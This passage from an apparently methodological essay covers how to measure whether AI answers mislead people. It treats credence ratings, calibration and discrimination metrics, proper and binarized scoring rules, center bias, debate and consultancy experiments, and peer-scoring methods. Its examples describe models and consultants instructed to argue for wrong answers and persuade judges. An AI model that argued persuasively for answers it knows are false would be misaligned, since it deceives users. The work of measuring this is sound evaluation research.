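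Even the order of verbal responses is therefore reliable only within one rater, since one person's "possible" may stand for a higher probability than another's "likely". It may not be reliable across questions either. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* also reports that people take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare, and when its consequences are severe.

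### Five points in the running example

With a coarse numerical scale, we must also assume that raters choose the point nearest to their credence. On Wen and colleagues' five-point scale, which runs from 0 to 100 in steps of 25, the running example's credences of 0.55 and 0.45 would both become 50, and those of 0.95 would become 100.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True mean shift toward B, in points | 5 | 25 |
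| Mean shift on the five-point scale | 0 | 30 |
| Ratings above 50 | 0% | 60% |
| Forced yes/no with a threshold of 0.5 | 100% | 60% |

Model 1 misled every rater, but this scale shows no effect. Model 2's measured effect grows by a fifth, partly because the four raters who moved toward the truth now appear not to have moved. The approval rates disagree because Wen and colleagues' cut-off, "above 50", requires a credence above 0.625 rather than 0.5, since a rater approves only when their credence is nearer to 75 than to 50 on the scale.

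The example is close to a worst case because everyone starts at 0.5. If the starting credences had been spread evenly between the scale's points, a true shift of 5 percentage points would have moved about one rater in five across a rounding boundary. Each of those raters would have recorded a shift of 25, so the average would have been correct, at 5. Coarse scales are therefore tolerable when raters begin with varied opinions and the researcher wants only an average, but they are a poor choice for questions that leave most people at 50-50. Finer scales help, though many people round on those too.

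### Calibration and discrimination

Researchers can judge the accuracy of these ratings only by comparing them with the facts over many answers, since a person may reasonably give 70% to an answer that turns out to be false. The most thorough study of this kind is *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), which uses two measures.

Expected calibration error (ECE) shows how far stated probabilities depart from how often the answers are right. The researcher sorts ratings into equal-width bins, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of ratings in the bin:

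ECE = Σ (ratings in bin ÷ all ratings) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUC = (1 ÷ (R × W)) × Σ Σ I(rating of right answer i > rating of wrong answer j)

Here R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers, the sums run over every pair, and I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Perfect discrimination gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

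Suppose a rater gives 90% to 20 answers and 60% to another 20, and 12 answers in each group are right. The gap between rating and accuracy is 30 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.15. The AUC is 0.5 because the answers with higher ratings are right no more often. If the rater had given 60% to all 40 answers, the ECE would have been zero and the AUC still 0.5, so a rater can be well calibrated without having any idea which answers are wrong.

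The 0.5 in this example depends on how ties are counted. The formula as printed counts a tie as zero, which would make the AUC 0.25 for the first set of ratings and zero for the second. The usual convention counts a tie as half a success, and only this version gives 0.5 for guessing. The difference is small on a 100-point slider, but ties are common on a five-point scale, so AUCs from studies that treat them differently can't be compared.

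AUC depends only on the order of a rater's answers, so it does not change if the rater distorts the scale but keeps the answers in the same order. Calculating ECE requires reading the answers as literal probabilities.

### What people think language models know

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States and showed each of them a model's answers to 40 questions, along with the model's explanations. Participants gave the probability that each answer was correct. They were paid a flat $8 or $5, depending on the version, so they earned no more for careful ratings than for careless ones.

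GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered the multiple-choice questions, which came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. GPT-4o-mini answered the short-answer questions, which came from a trivia collection. All three models are far weaker than those of 2026. For comparison, the researchers extracted each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible outputs. Participants never saw these probabilities.

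| Answers from | ECE, participants | ECE, model | AUC, participants | AUC, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.104 | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM2 | 0.291 | 0.154 | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.165 | 0.141 | 0.593 | 0.781 |

Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on the multiple-choice questions they were mostly overconfident. The way the researchers chose the questions could explain part of the overconfidence. They sampled evenly across levels of model confidence, which brought in many hard questions. GPT-4o-mini got 85% of a large set of trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the experiment, so participants with a fair idea of its usual accuracy would have rated it too high. The sampling can't explain the result for PaLM2, whose accuracy was about 50% on both the full set and the sample, and whose answers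 produced the largest calibration error.

The participants had little relevant knowledge of their own. They also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and stated confidence. Longer explanations raised participants' ratings, and even a short explanation raised them above a bare "I am sure that the answer is A". But the extra text didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements), so the increase presumably applied to wrong answers too. Participants didn't rate the answers before reading the explanations, but the researchers varied the explanations across the same questions, so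 the results are still evidence that length alone can move readers further toward a false answer.

Wording had an even stronger effect. For all three models, ratings rose as the wording of the explanations went from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings of explanations whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, the participants' AUC rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. They chose the cut-offs for "matched" on the same data, which inflates the result. For GPT-3.5, the average AUC over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.649, well above the original 0.589.

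### Correct, sure or trustworthy

Participants in that study rated the probability that an answer was correct, which is the credence required to test for deception. Many studies use questions that sound similar but measure something else.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked online workers to rate how confident each answer sounded from 0 to 100, ignoring whether it was correct. Workers were supposed to give a refusal to answer 0. If that rating were read as a credence in one of two options, it would mean certainty that the option is false, but a refusal gives the reader no evidence either way.

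Readers can separate a speaker's certainty from their own. Belem and colleagues repeated their experiment with statements that people could check against general knowledge, such as that Mars is the nearest planet to the sun, and asked how likely the speaker thought each one was. People's readings of the phrases were typically 9.4 points from the group's averages, compared with 8.9 before. But the better people are at this, the less their ratings of a model's certainty show about what they believe. Someone can recognize that an answer expresses total certainty and still disbelieve it. That disbelief can be justified, since about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025).

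Ratings of how sure an answer sounds also vary more than published averages suggest. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings and kept 12,762. They discarded those more than one standard deviation from the average given by workers who had followed the instructions on refusals. The instructions also gave an example that rated a sentence beginning "I believe" at 60, which may account for some of the remaining agreement. The researchers say that either 30% or 70% would be a reasonable reading of such a sentence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by representing each answer with a distribution of readings instead of a single number. Reporting the distribution would be useful for credences too. Model 2's mean of 0.75 matches none of its raters' credences, and only the spread distinguishes it from a model that left all ten raters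 at 0.75.

Ratings of trust can also differ from ratings of accuracy. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medication. Participants rated the gardening and physics answers as equally accurate but trusted the gardening chatbot slightly more. The trust question was about "the responses from this AI chatbot" in general, so people may have been thinking about what else it could get wrong, or about the consequences of an error.

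The accuracy question in that study doesn't measure credence either. Its scale ran from "completely inaccurate" to "completely accurate", and the wrong gardening answer gave bad advice on water and light but the right temperature. An expert who was certain of this could still choose the middle of the scale. Participants rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 on average and wrong ones 3.63, but converting these averages to probabilities of 69% and 66% would be unjustified.

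Asking people how confident the AI is adds another ambiguity. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some took "85% confidence" to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

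Two groups can even hold different general opinions of a model when it shifts their beliefs about a particular answer by about the same amount. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, students discussed five questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer to each. The first four assigned answers were all right for some students and all wrong for others, but no student learned which. Afterward, students with the consistently wrong assistant reported more errors, 4.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.0. Yet on the fifth question, that assistant had moved students' credences about as much as the other had, by an average of 45 points compared with 46. A researcher who had asked only about reliability would have wrongly concluded that the students with the wrong assistant were harder to persuade.

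### Ratings and switching rates side by side

The same experiments show how much a rating can add to a verdict, because Jones and colleagues report both the share of students who switched to the assistant's answer and the average change in confidence. The figures below are for the fifth question, among students who had a conversation and received no feedback. The assistant always disagreed with the student on this question. In the first row, it argued for the right answer about half the time, and whether it was right made no clear difference to how well it persuaded. In the second row, it always argued for the wrong answer.

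| Student's initial confidence | Switched to the assistant's answer | Mean shift toward it, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Low (23% on average) | 88–90% | 43–46 |
| High (95% on average) | 38–48% | 35–42 |

The assistant was about twice as persuasive when students were unsure, as measured by their verdicts, but the difference was small when measured by their confidence ratings. This is because high-confidence students switched answers less often but moved much further when they did. A student who went from 23% confidence in one answer to 75% in the other moved about 50 points, while a student who went from 95% in one to 80% in the other moved almost 90.

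Ratings also detect when people keep the right answer but become less sure of it. Across all the high-confidence conditions, including some in which the assistant gave only a one-line hint, 29% of students switched answers and the mean shift in credence was 29 points. Average confidence afterward was 81%. If students who switched and students who didn't ended up equally confident, those who didn't switch lost about 7 points of credence each, which accounts for roughly 5 of the 29 points.

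## Bets and scoring rules: paying raters to report what they believe

A rater paid a flat fee earns the same for a careless 70% as for a careful one, and a badly designed bonus, like the one Wen and colleagues used for programming, can make overstatement profitable. Economists have spent decades designing payments that earn people the most when they report what they believe. They start from the idea that people's credences show in the bets they would accept. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014) traces this idea to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and later to Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage.

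### Credence as a betting price

A ticket pays $10 if option B is correct and nothing otherwise. On the betting definition, a rater's credence in B is the highest price they would pay for the ticket, divided by $10. In the running example, Model 2 left six raters with a credence of 0.95, so they would pay up to $9.50. It left the other four at 0.45, so they would pay up to $4.50.

The researcher learns much less than this from a single offer. If a rater buys the ticket for $6, the researcher learns only that the rater's credence is above 0.6. A verdict gives the same kind of information, except that here the researcher chose the threshold and knows what it is.

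To find the price itself, the researcher can ask the rater for it and then draw a price at random. If the random price is below the stated one, the rater buys the ticket at the random price; otherwise there is no sale. A rater who overstates the price may have to buy the ticket for more than it is worth to them, and one who understates it may miss a chance to buy it for less than it is worth, so the honest price is best. Gary Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak introduced this method in 1964.

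However, a ticket's worth to a rater also depends on how they feel about risk. Suppose a rater values money by its square root, so that $4 is only twice as good as $1. At a credence of 0.5, this rater would swap the ticket for a sure $2.50, and a researcher who divided by $10 would infer a credence of 0.25. The rater would value a ticket for option A at $2.50 too, so the two inferred credences would add up to 0.5 rather than 1.

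### The quadratic and logarithmic rules

A scoring rule replaces a series of bets with one report. Let p be the rater's credence that an answer is correct and q the probability they report. The quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, pays the following shares of some maximum amount:

1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct

1 − q² if the answer is wrong

This is 1 minus half the Brier score from the first section. To see that the rule is proper, take the payment the rater expects:

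p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − q²]

Multiplying out gives 1 − p + 2pq − q², which is the same as

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The report q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q equals p and lowers the expected payment otherwise, so only an honest report maximizes the expected payment. The expected loss from misreporting is the square of the difference between q and p. A rater whose report is 10 percentage points away from their credence loses an expected 0.01, or 1% of the maximum payment, whatever that credence is.

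The logarithmic rule pays ln q if the answer is correct and ln(1 − q) if it is wrong, usually with a constant added to avoid negative payments. The expected payment is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so this rule is proper too. It is stricter than the quadratic rule near the ends of the scale. A rater whose credence is 0.50 but who reports 0.60 expects to lose 0.03 bits, while one whose credence is 0.95 but who reports 0.85 expects to lose 0.07 bits. A rater who reports 0 for a correct answer loses an infinite amount, so experimenters have to cap the penalty, and Schlag and colleagues point out that the capped rule is no longer strictly proper.

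Some scoring rules look sensible but are not proper. A linear rule, for example, pays q if the answer is correct and 1 − q if it is wrong, where q is the rater's reported credence. Anyone with a credence above 0.5 then expects to earn the most by reporting 100%. All ten of Model 1's raters, whose credence in the false option is 0.55, would appear certain of it.

Both proofs assume that raters care only about the average payment. Risk-averse raters also care about the gap between their payments for being right and being wrong, and under the quadratic rule they can narrow it by moving their report toward 50%. At exactly 50%, the payment is 0.75 of the maximum either way. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, treats this way of avoiding risk as the central problem with the quadratic rule. For a rater who values money by its square root, the best report is about 0.90 at a credence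 of 0.95 and about 0.54 at 0.55. These distortions are not huge, but they all pull reports toward 50% and would shrink the measured shifts of both models.

Ramsey suggested keeping the stakes small. Schlag and colleagues report that this helps only for some forms of risk aversion, and small stakes also weaken the reason to pay raters at all. Another remedy is to first ask each person about events with known probabilities, such as dice throws, and use their errors to correct their later reports. This fails for people who report 50% for a whole range of probabilities, because their 50% could reflect any credence in that range.

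### Paying with chances of a prize

A more thorough solution is to fix the prize and let the report determine only the chance of winning it. Anyone who prefers $8 to nothing should want the highest chance of getting it, however they feel about risk. There are two common ways to do this.

The first applies the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method to probabilities instead of prices. Several researchers arrived at versions of it from 1973 onward, and economists often cite Edi Karni's from 2009. Picture a list of 100 rows, each with a choice between two ways to win $8:

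- Option 1 is the same in every row: the rater wins if B is correct.
- Option 2 is a lottery with a known chance of winning, which is 1% in the first row, 2% in the second and so on up to 100%.

The rater reports a number such as 95, which commits them to betting on B in the first 95 rows and taking the lottery in the rest. A computer then picks one row at random and carries out the rater's choice in it. If a rater with a credence of 0.95 reports 85 instead, only their choices in rows 86 to 95 change. In those rows, they get a lottery with an 86% to 95% chance of winning instead of a bet they think has a 95% chance. The computer picks one of those rows a tenth of the time, and the average loss when it does is about 5 percentage points, so misreporting lowers the rater's estimated chance of winning by about half a percentage point overall.

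Healy notes in *Explaining the BDM* that people using the list version only have to avoid choosing options they consider worse, and don't have to calculate any combined probabilities.

The second method, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui named the binarized scoring rule in 2013, does require such a calculation. It turns the quadratic rule's payments into chances of winning, so the rater wins with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it does not. An experimenter can apply the rule without showing any formula by drawing two random numbers between 0 and 1. The rater wins if their report is above the smaller number when the event happens, or below the larger number when it doesn't.

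The earlier proof still applies, with "chance of winning" in place of "payment". Here are the odds for one of the raters whom Model 2 left with a credence of 0.95 in B:

| Reported credence in B | Chance of winning if B is correct | Chance of winning if A is correct | Overall chance, given a credence of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99.75% | 9.75% | 95.25% |
| 0.85 | 97.75% | 27.75% | 94.25% |
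| 0.75 | 93.75% | 43.75% | 91.25% |
| 0.50 | 75% | 75% | 75% |

By reporting 0.85, the rater lowers their chance of winning the prize by 2 percentage points in the case they expect and raises it by 18 in the other. Their overall chance falls by 1 percentage point, which is worth 8 cents if the prize is $8. If all six of these raters did the same, Model 2's measured shift would fall from 25 points to 19. If each of Model 1's raters reported 0.50 instead of 0.55, its measured shift would be zero, and each rater would lose only a quarter of a percentage point, or 2 cents.

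### Center bias when people see the odds

The binarized rule became popular with experimental economists because it should work for people with any attitude to risk. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether it works in practice. They told participants the correct probability so that they would know what participants ought to report.

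A computer chose between a red urn and a blue urn. Undergraduates saw the probability that it would choose red (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) and used a slider to report how likely the red urn was, for a chance at $8. They made two more reports after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn. The main test was the first report, for which they only had to repeat the probability on the screen. Danz and colleagues counted any other number as a false report. Each session had ten rounds, and about 60 people took part in each version.

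All participants read, truthfully, that reporting their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The four versions differed in what else participants learned. In the full-information version, the screen showed the chance of winning under each urn for any slider position, and participants got feedback on their odds after each round. A second version added a calculator for the overall chance of winning. A third described the two-random-numbers procedure in words, without odds, and a fourth gave no details of the rule.

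| What participants learned about the rule | False reports | False reports when the probability was not 50% | Reports that moved toward 50% when the probability was not 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the odds | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| All the odds, plus a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Description without odds | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

People who knew the incentives in full were almost twice as likely to misreport as people who knew nothing about them. Most of the difference came from reports that moved toward the center. With full information, false reports missed the stated probability by 17 points on average, so they were not just small slips of the slider. Only 15% of participants with full information were truthful in all ten rounds, compared with 50% of those with no details.

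In a fifth version, participants started without the odds and learned them gradually from feedback. Their false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. Danz and colleagues also had people choose directly among the pairs of odds, without asking about their beliefs. Most did not pick the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, and their choices also leaned toward the center.

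Some participants explained in a questionnaire that they stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer picked. They seem to have disliked having a low chance with one of the urns, even when the computer was unlikely to pick it. Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain the misreporting, because a separate measure of participants' risk attitudes did not predict who misreported. The calculator reduced misreporting but didn't eliminate it, which suggests that difficulty combining the odds was part of the cause.

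Center bias can also hide a real difference between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which men are more confident than women of winning a contest at adding numbers. When participants did not see the odds, men's reported chance of coming first was 15 points higher than women's after accounting for performance. When participants saw the odds, the gap was 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A study comparing two AI models could miss a real difference in the same way, particularly if one of them leaves many raters nearly certain.

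It is less clear how general the effect is. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025), in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, confirmed the center bias by reanalyzing the original data. This supports the calculations but does not show that other people behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment for 140 participants but had only 8 in the end.

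The main contrary evidence comes from Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*. They had pairs of people agree on a report through a chat window, then searched the chats for plans to report something other than what they believed. Healy's lecture slides, *ExpEcon Methods* (2026), give the results. Ten of the teams under the binarized rule discussed how different reports would change their odds, but hardly any then departed from their stated belief. When people answered alone under the binarized rule, 97% correctly reported a 60% chance of drawing a red marble when 12 of 20 were red, and 85% correctly reported 50% in another easy question.

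Probabilities of 50% and 60% leave little room for a pull toward the center, so this is a weaker test than the one with urns at 20% and 80%. But Danz and colleagues found 25% false reports even at 50%, so the results conflict somewhat. Healy suspects the effect came from the original screen, where participants clicked on a slider while the displayed odds kept changing. Healy adds that another experiment, with about 500 American adults online, also failed to reproduce the effect.

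The two sides recommend much the same procedure. Healy would explain the rule in the instructions but leave the details off the screen where people enter their reports. Danz and colleagues got nearly their best results from a description without odds, although they are uneasy about incentives that people don't fully understand. In their version with no details, participants could ask to see the exact rule afterward, and 1 of 60 did.

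### Whether payment helps at all

If people report more honestly when they know less about the incentives, researchers might get equally good reports without offering any. In *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, Burdea and Woon (2021) compared a flat fee with the binarized rule and the lottery method among 470 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. They found no difference in average accuracy on events with known probabilities, such as throws of a die, though the two incentivized methods helped less educated participants.

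The methods differed more when participants judged factual statements or estimated how many other people knew the answers. The flat fee led to the most reports of exactly 50%, and the binarized rule to the fewest. Burdea and Woon suggest that payment made people think long enough to form an opinion. A 50% given without thought looks the same as a real credence of 0.5. If raters give 50% without thinking both before and after reading an AI answer, the measured shift is zero however much the answer changed their credence.

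Newer results are less favorable to payment. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) again compared the three approaches on probabilities that participants could work out. The binarized rule produced larger errors than simply asking, as did the lottery method to a lesser extent, and both paid methods took more time and effort. According to a summary of the study, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, people who were good with numbers made fewer errors under the lottery method, but not under the binarized rule.

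Evidence from older laboratory studies favored payment. Danz and colleagues cite several studies in which proper rules did better than improper ones, and others in which paid reports did better than unpaid ones. Hossain and Okui found that the binarized rule outperformed the quadratic rule, and Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, got the same result when they tested each rule on a different group. Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, surveyed the field and concluded that beliefs elicited in laboratories are meaningful despite the problems.

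These findings conflict less than they seem to. Comparing the binarized and quadratic rules tests which paid method is better, but an unpaid question might beat both. Reports can also be better in different ways. As Burdea and Woon read the laboratory evidence, paid reports predicted people's own later choices better than unpaid ones did, but were no closer to the objective truth. Predicting choices matters more for a test of deception, which aims to learn what a rater believes, true or not. The settings also differ, since laboratories have captive students and long instructions, while an online rater may be hurrying to the next task.

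Healy's slides report that under the linear rule, which pays most for reports of 0 or 100, a few more participants gave those answers when working alone, but teams behaved as usual. Only one of more than 30 people mentioned the opportunity, and their partner dismissed it. Many people apparently report what they think even when the rule rewards them for doing otherwise, which should worry anyone who relies on precise incentives.

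None of this evidence accounts for the effort of reading. Repeating a number from a screen takes no effort, but judging an AI model's argument may take several minutes. Money could make raters read more carefully even if it doesn't make them more honest. On present evidence, the best choice seems to be a modest prize under a proper scoring rule. Researchers would tell raters, truthfully, that honest reports give them the best chance of winning, but would not show them a table of odds. A comparison group paid a flat fee would show whether the prize changed anything. More careful reading can also change how much an answer persuades people, so researchers studying how ordinary users react may prefer the flat fee.

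### Credences of judges in debate experiments

Research on debate between AI systems already uses scored credences. In debate, two systems argue for opposite answers, and a person who knows less than they do decides which is right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested this mostly with human debaters, many from New York University's debate team. Each question had two options and came from QuALITY, the collection that Wen and colleagues later used. The debaters had read the story each question was about, but the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations.

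The judge reported a probability for each option before the first argument and again after every round, then chose whether to continue. The final score was

log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

The first part is the logarithmic rule, and the second discourages judges from continuing when they no longer expect to learn much. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. One who ends at 95% loses 0.07 if right and 4.32 if wrong. The screen showed judges both possible scores for their current report. Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their scores, which affected only their place on a leaderboard.

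Michael and colleagues compared debate with what they call consultancy, where the judge talks to a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is closer than debate to a person reading one AI model's answer. The judges' starting credences were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, which is also close to the running example.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy |
|---|---|---|
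| Judges' accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Information gained per round | 0.09 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Expected calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

Judges in consultancies chose the right answer 74% of the time, yet they scored worse on average than if they had reported 50% and stopped. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for most of the shortfall. Without it, they would still have scored only about −1, because their confident mistakes canceled out what they gained from being right. Counting right and wrong verdicts would not have revealed this. Dishonest consultants persuaded judges to choose the wrong answer 40% of the time, and judging by the scores, some of those judges seem to have become very sure of it.

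The information per round is Skyrms's measure applied to the correct answer, averaged over honest and dishonest consultants. A researcher could measure how misleading the consultants were by taking only the dishonest half and calculating how far credences shifted toward the option they argued for. This is possible because the design collects credences both before and after the arguments.

The incentives had mixed effects, if any. Judges in every condition were overconfident when they reported 90% or more, and in human debates they were right 88% of the time when they reported at least 95%. Center bias would have made them underconfident instead. Leaderboards can encourage extreme reports, because a person who wants to finish first may gain more from a lucky gamble than from a good average. Ranking judges on their average over many debates reduces the incentive to gamble, and ordinary overconfidence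 could explain the result equally well. Six of the 19 participants were members of the research team, so the participants may have understood and cared about the scoring far more than typical raters would.

### Settling the bet

A bet on an answer can pay out only when someone knows whether the answer is correct. This is simple for questions with an established answer key, but nobody has a key for many of the questions people might most want an AI model's help with.

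Even existing keys contain errors. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a set of unpublished physics calculations, Chandra and colleagues first marked several of an AI model's correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors. Michael and colleagues asked debaters after each debate whether the official answer was correct. The debaters called it ambiguous in 10% of cases and more or less wrong in another 3%. From this, the researchers estimated that a perfect judge would agree with the key about 92.5% of the time.

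A rater whose pay depends on the key has a reason to predict the key instead of the truth. Michael and colleagues accepted this and told judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. The two can come apart even for an honest and fully rational rater. Suppose the key is wrong 7.5% of the time, independently of what the rater thinks, and the rater has a credence of 0.95 in B. The probability that the key says B is then

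0.95 × 0.925 + 0.05 × 0.075 = 0.88

A proper scoring rule makes 0.88 the best report. This is the rater's probability that the answer key will mark the answer correct, which is slightly different from their probability that the answer is correct, so the report looks like center bias. Researchers can avoid most of this distortion by verifying their keys and telling raters they have done so.

When checking answers is expensive, researchers can base payment on a random sample. Raters report a credence for every answer, and experts check only the sampled answers to settle the bets. A rater's best report stays the same, because the chance that an answer is checked doesn't depend on the credence reported for it. But the incentive to report accurately is weaker unless the prizes grow to compensate. If experts check one answer in ten, misreporting a credence by 10 points lowers the rater's chance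 of winning by 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.

Experts have to check a random sample of the answers, and raters have to know that the sample is random. If experts check only answers that look suspicious, a rater who wants the highest expected payment should report how likely the answer is to be correct given that it looked suspicious to an expert, which is usually lower than their credence. The researcher can calculate shifts toward false answers only for the answers that experts checked, because nobody knows which option is false for the rest.

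### Scoring raters against one another

Some methods need no answer key and instead compare raters with one another. The simplest pays a rater for giving the same verdict as another rater picked at random, which gives people a reason to hide unusual opinions. Of the ten raters who read Model 2's answer, four think that B is probably wrong. One of these four would match three of the other nine raters by saying so, but six by pretending to accept B. A doubter who guesses that the answer fooled most people therefore earns more by pretending to agree with them, and the model then looks more misleading than it was.

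Schlag and colleagues describe two more refined methods. In one, from a 2005 paper by Miller and colleagues, the researcher uses each rater's report to predict another rater's report and scores the prediction with a proper scoring rule. Each rater then does best by reporting honestly if everyone else does, but honest reporting is not the only stable outcome, and the researcher has to know what all raters believed at the start.

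The other method is Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" of 2004. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns more when it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score of an answer = ln(actual share of raters who gave it ÷ average predicted share)

The average prediction is a geometric mean, and raters also earn something for accurate predictions. Suppose Model 2's six believers predict that 80% of raters will choose B, and its four doubters predict 70%. The average prediction for A is about 24%, but 40% choose it, so A scores 0.53 and B scores −0.23. The doubters, who choose A, therefore score higher despite being in the minority. The theory assumes a large group, so this ten-rater example only illustrates the arithmetic.

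The method cannot expose an error that everyone shares. Model 1 left all ten raters leaning toward B. If all of them choose B and they had predicted 90% on average, B scores 0.11, and nothing in the data suggests that it is false. The method has still measured belief, since the raters did lean toward B and honestly said so. But a researcher who doesn't know that B is false can't tell whether the model misled or informed them. Persuasive wrong answers produce shared errors like this one, so peer scoring can at best encourage honest reports, and researchers need another source to determine which answer is true.

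Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 such methods and found limited and mostly weak evidence that they make people more truthful.

### Paying for a verdict and a credence together

Many studies ask raters for both a verdict and a credence, and paying for both can distort the verdict. *How to Ask for Belief Statistics Without Distortion?* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) analyzes the general problem. In its example, a contestant facing three much stronger opponents would earn more from a fixed rate per problem than from a tournament. If she also earns money for predicting her result correctly, she may enter the tournament because she can be certain of coming last.

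The same thing can happen with AI answers when a question has three options. Suppose a rater gives 0.5 to A, 0.5 to B and 0 to C. The researcher pays $1 for a correct verdict and up to $3, under the quadratic rule, for the rater's credence that their own verdict is correct. If the rater chooses A and reports 0.5, they expect $0.50 for the verdict and $2.25 for the report, or $2.75 in total. If they choose C and report 0, they expect nothing for the verdict but the full $3 for the report. The rater therefore expects to earn more by choosing an answer they know is wrong. Paying for only one of the two at random doesn't solve this, since it halves both totals and C still earns more.

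Chen and colleagues solve this by asking the rater how likely each possible verdict is to be right, and scoring all of those reports. The rater answers the same questions whichever verdict they choose, so their choice can't make the questions easier. On a multiple-choice question, this means asking for a credence in every option. With two options, asking for the credence in "B is correct" instead of "my verdict is correct" is enough.

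A milder form of hedging can remain when raters are paid in money. A risk-averse rater who has chosen B can insure against being wrong by reporting a lower credence in B than they have. Paying for either the verdict or the credence at random helps here, because the rater can no longer use one payment to make up for the other. Healy's slides list two experiments on hedging, which found little or none of it, so this seems to be a smaller threat to measured shifts than center bias.

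## Choosing the better of two answers

A pairwise preference is a rater's choice of the better of two answers. Such choices are plentiful because developers use them to train reward models and public leaderboards use them to rank chatbots. Wen and colleagues used a reward model trained on votes from one such leaderboard, Chatbot Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes an Arena log of 1.8 million votes from less than 16 months. Choices are also easy to collect. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to say which answer they prefer than to give each one a calibrated score.

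These votes don't show how far answers move people toward false beliefs, because they only compare two answers with each other. Measuring that shift requires each rater's credence before and after reading an answer.

### Scores without a zero point

Researchers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score s and assumes that

chance of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)).

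This is a logistic function of the difference between the scores. When the scores are equal, the chance of choosing answer 1 is 50%, and it approaches 100% as answer 1's score rises relative to answer 2's. Equivalently, the difference in scores is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing answer 1.

Adding any constant k to every score leaves the differences unchanged, because (s₁ + k) − (s₂ + k) = s₁ − s₂, so every predicted choice stays the same. Votes therefore cannot determine the level of the scores, however many are collected. Statisticians set this level by convention, for instance by making the scores add up to zero.

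In the running example, both models argue for the wrong option, B. Suppose each rater picks the answer that would leave them more convinced of B if they read it alone. Six raters pick Model 2's answer, which would leave them with a credence in B of 0.95 rather than 0.55. The other four pick Model 1's, which would leave them at 0.55 rather than 0.45. Model 2 wins 60% to 40%, so the models' scores differ by ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41.

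The table adds two variations. In one, every credence after reading is half as large. In the other, Model 2's six believers end at only 0.56. The starting credence is always 0.5.

| | Original example | All credences halved | Believers at 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in B after Model 1's answer | ten at 0.55 | ten at 0.275 | ten at 0.55 |
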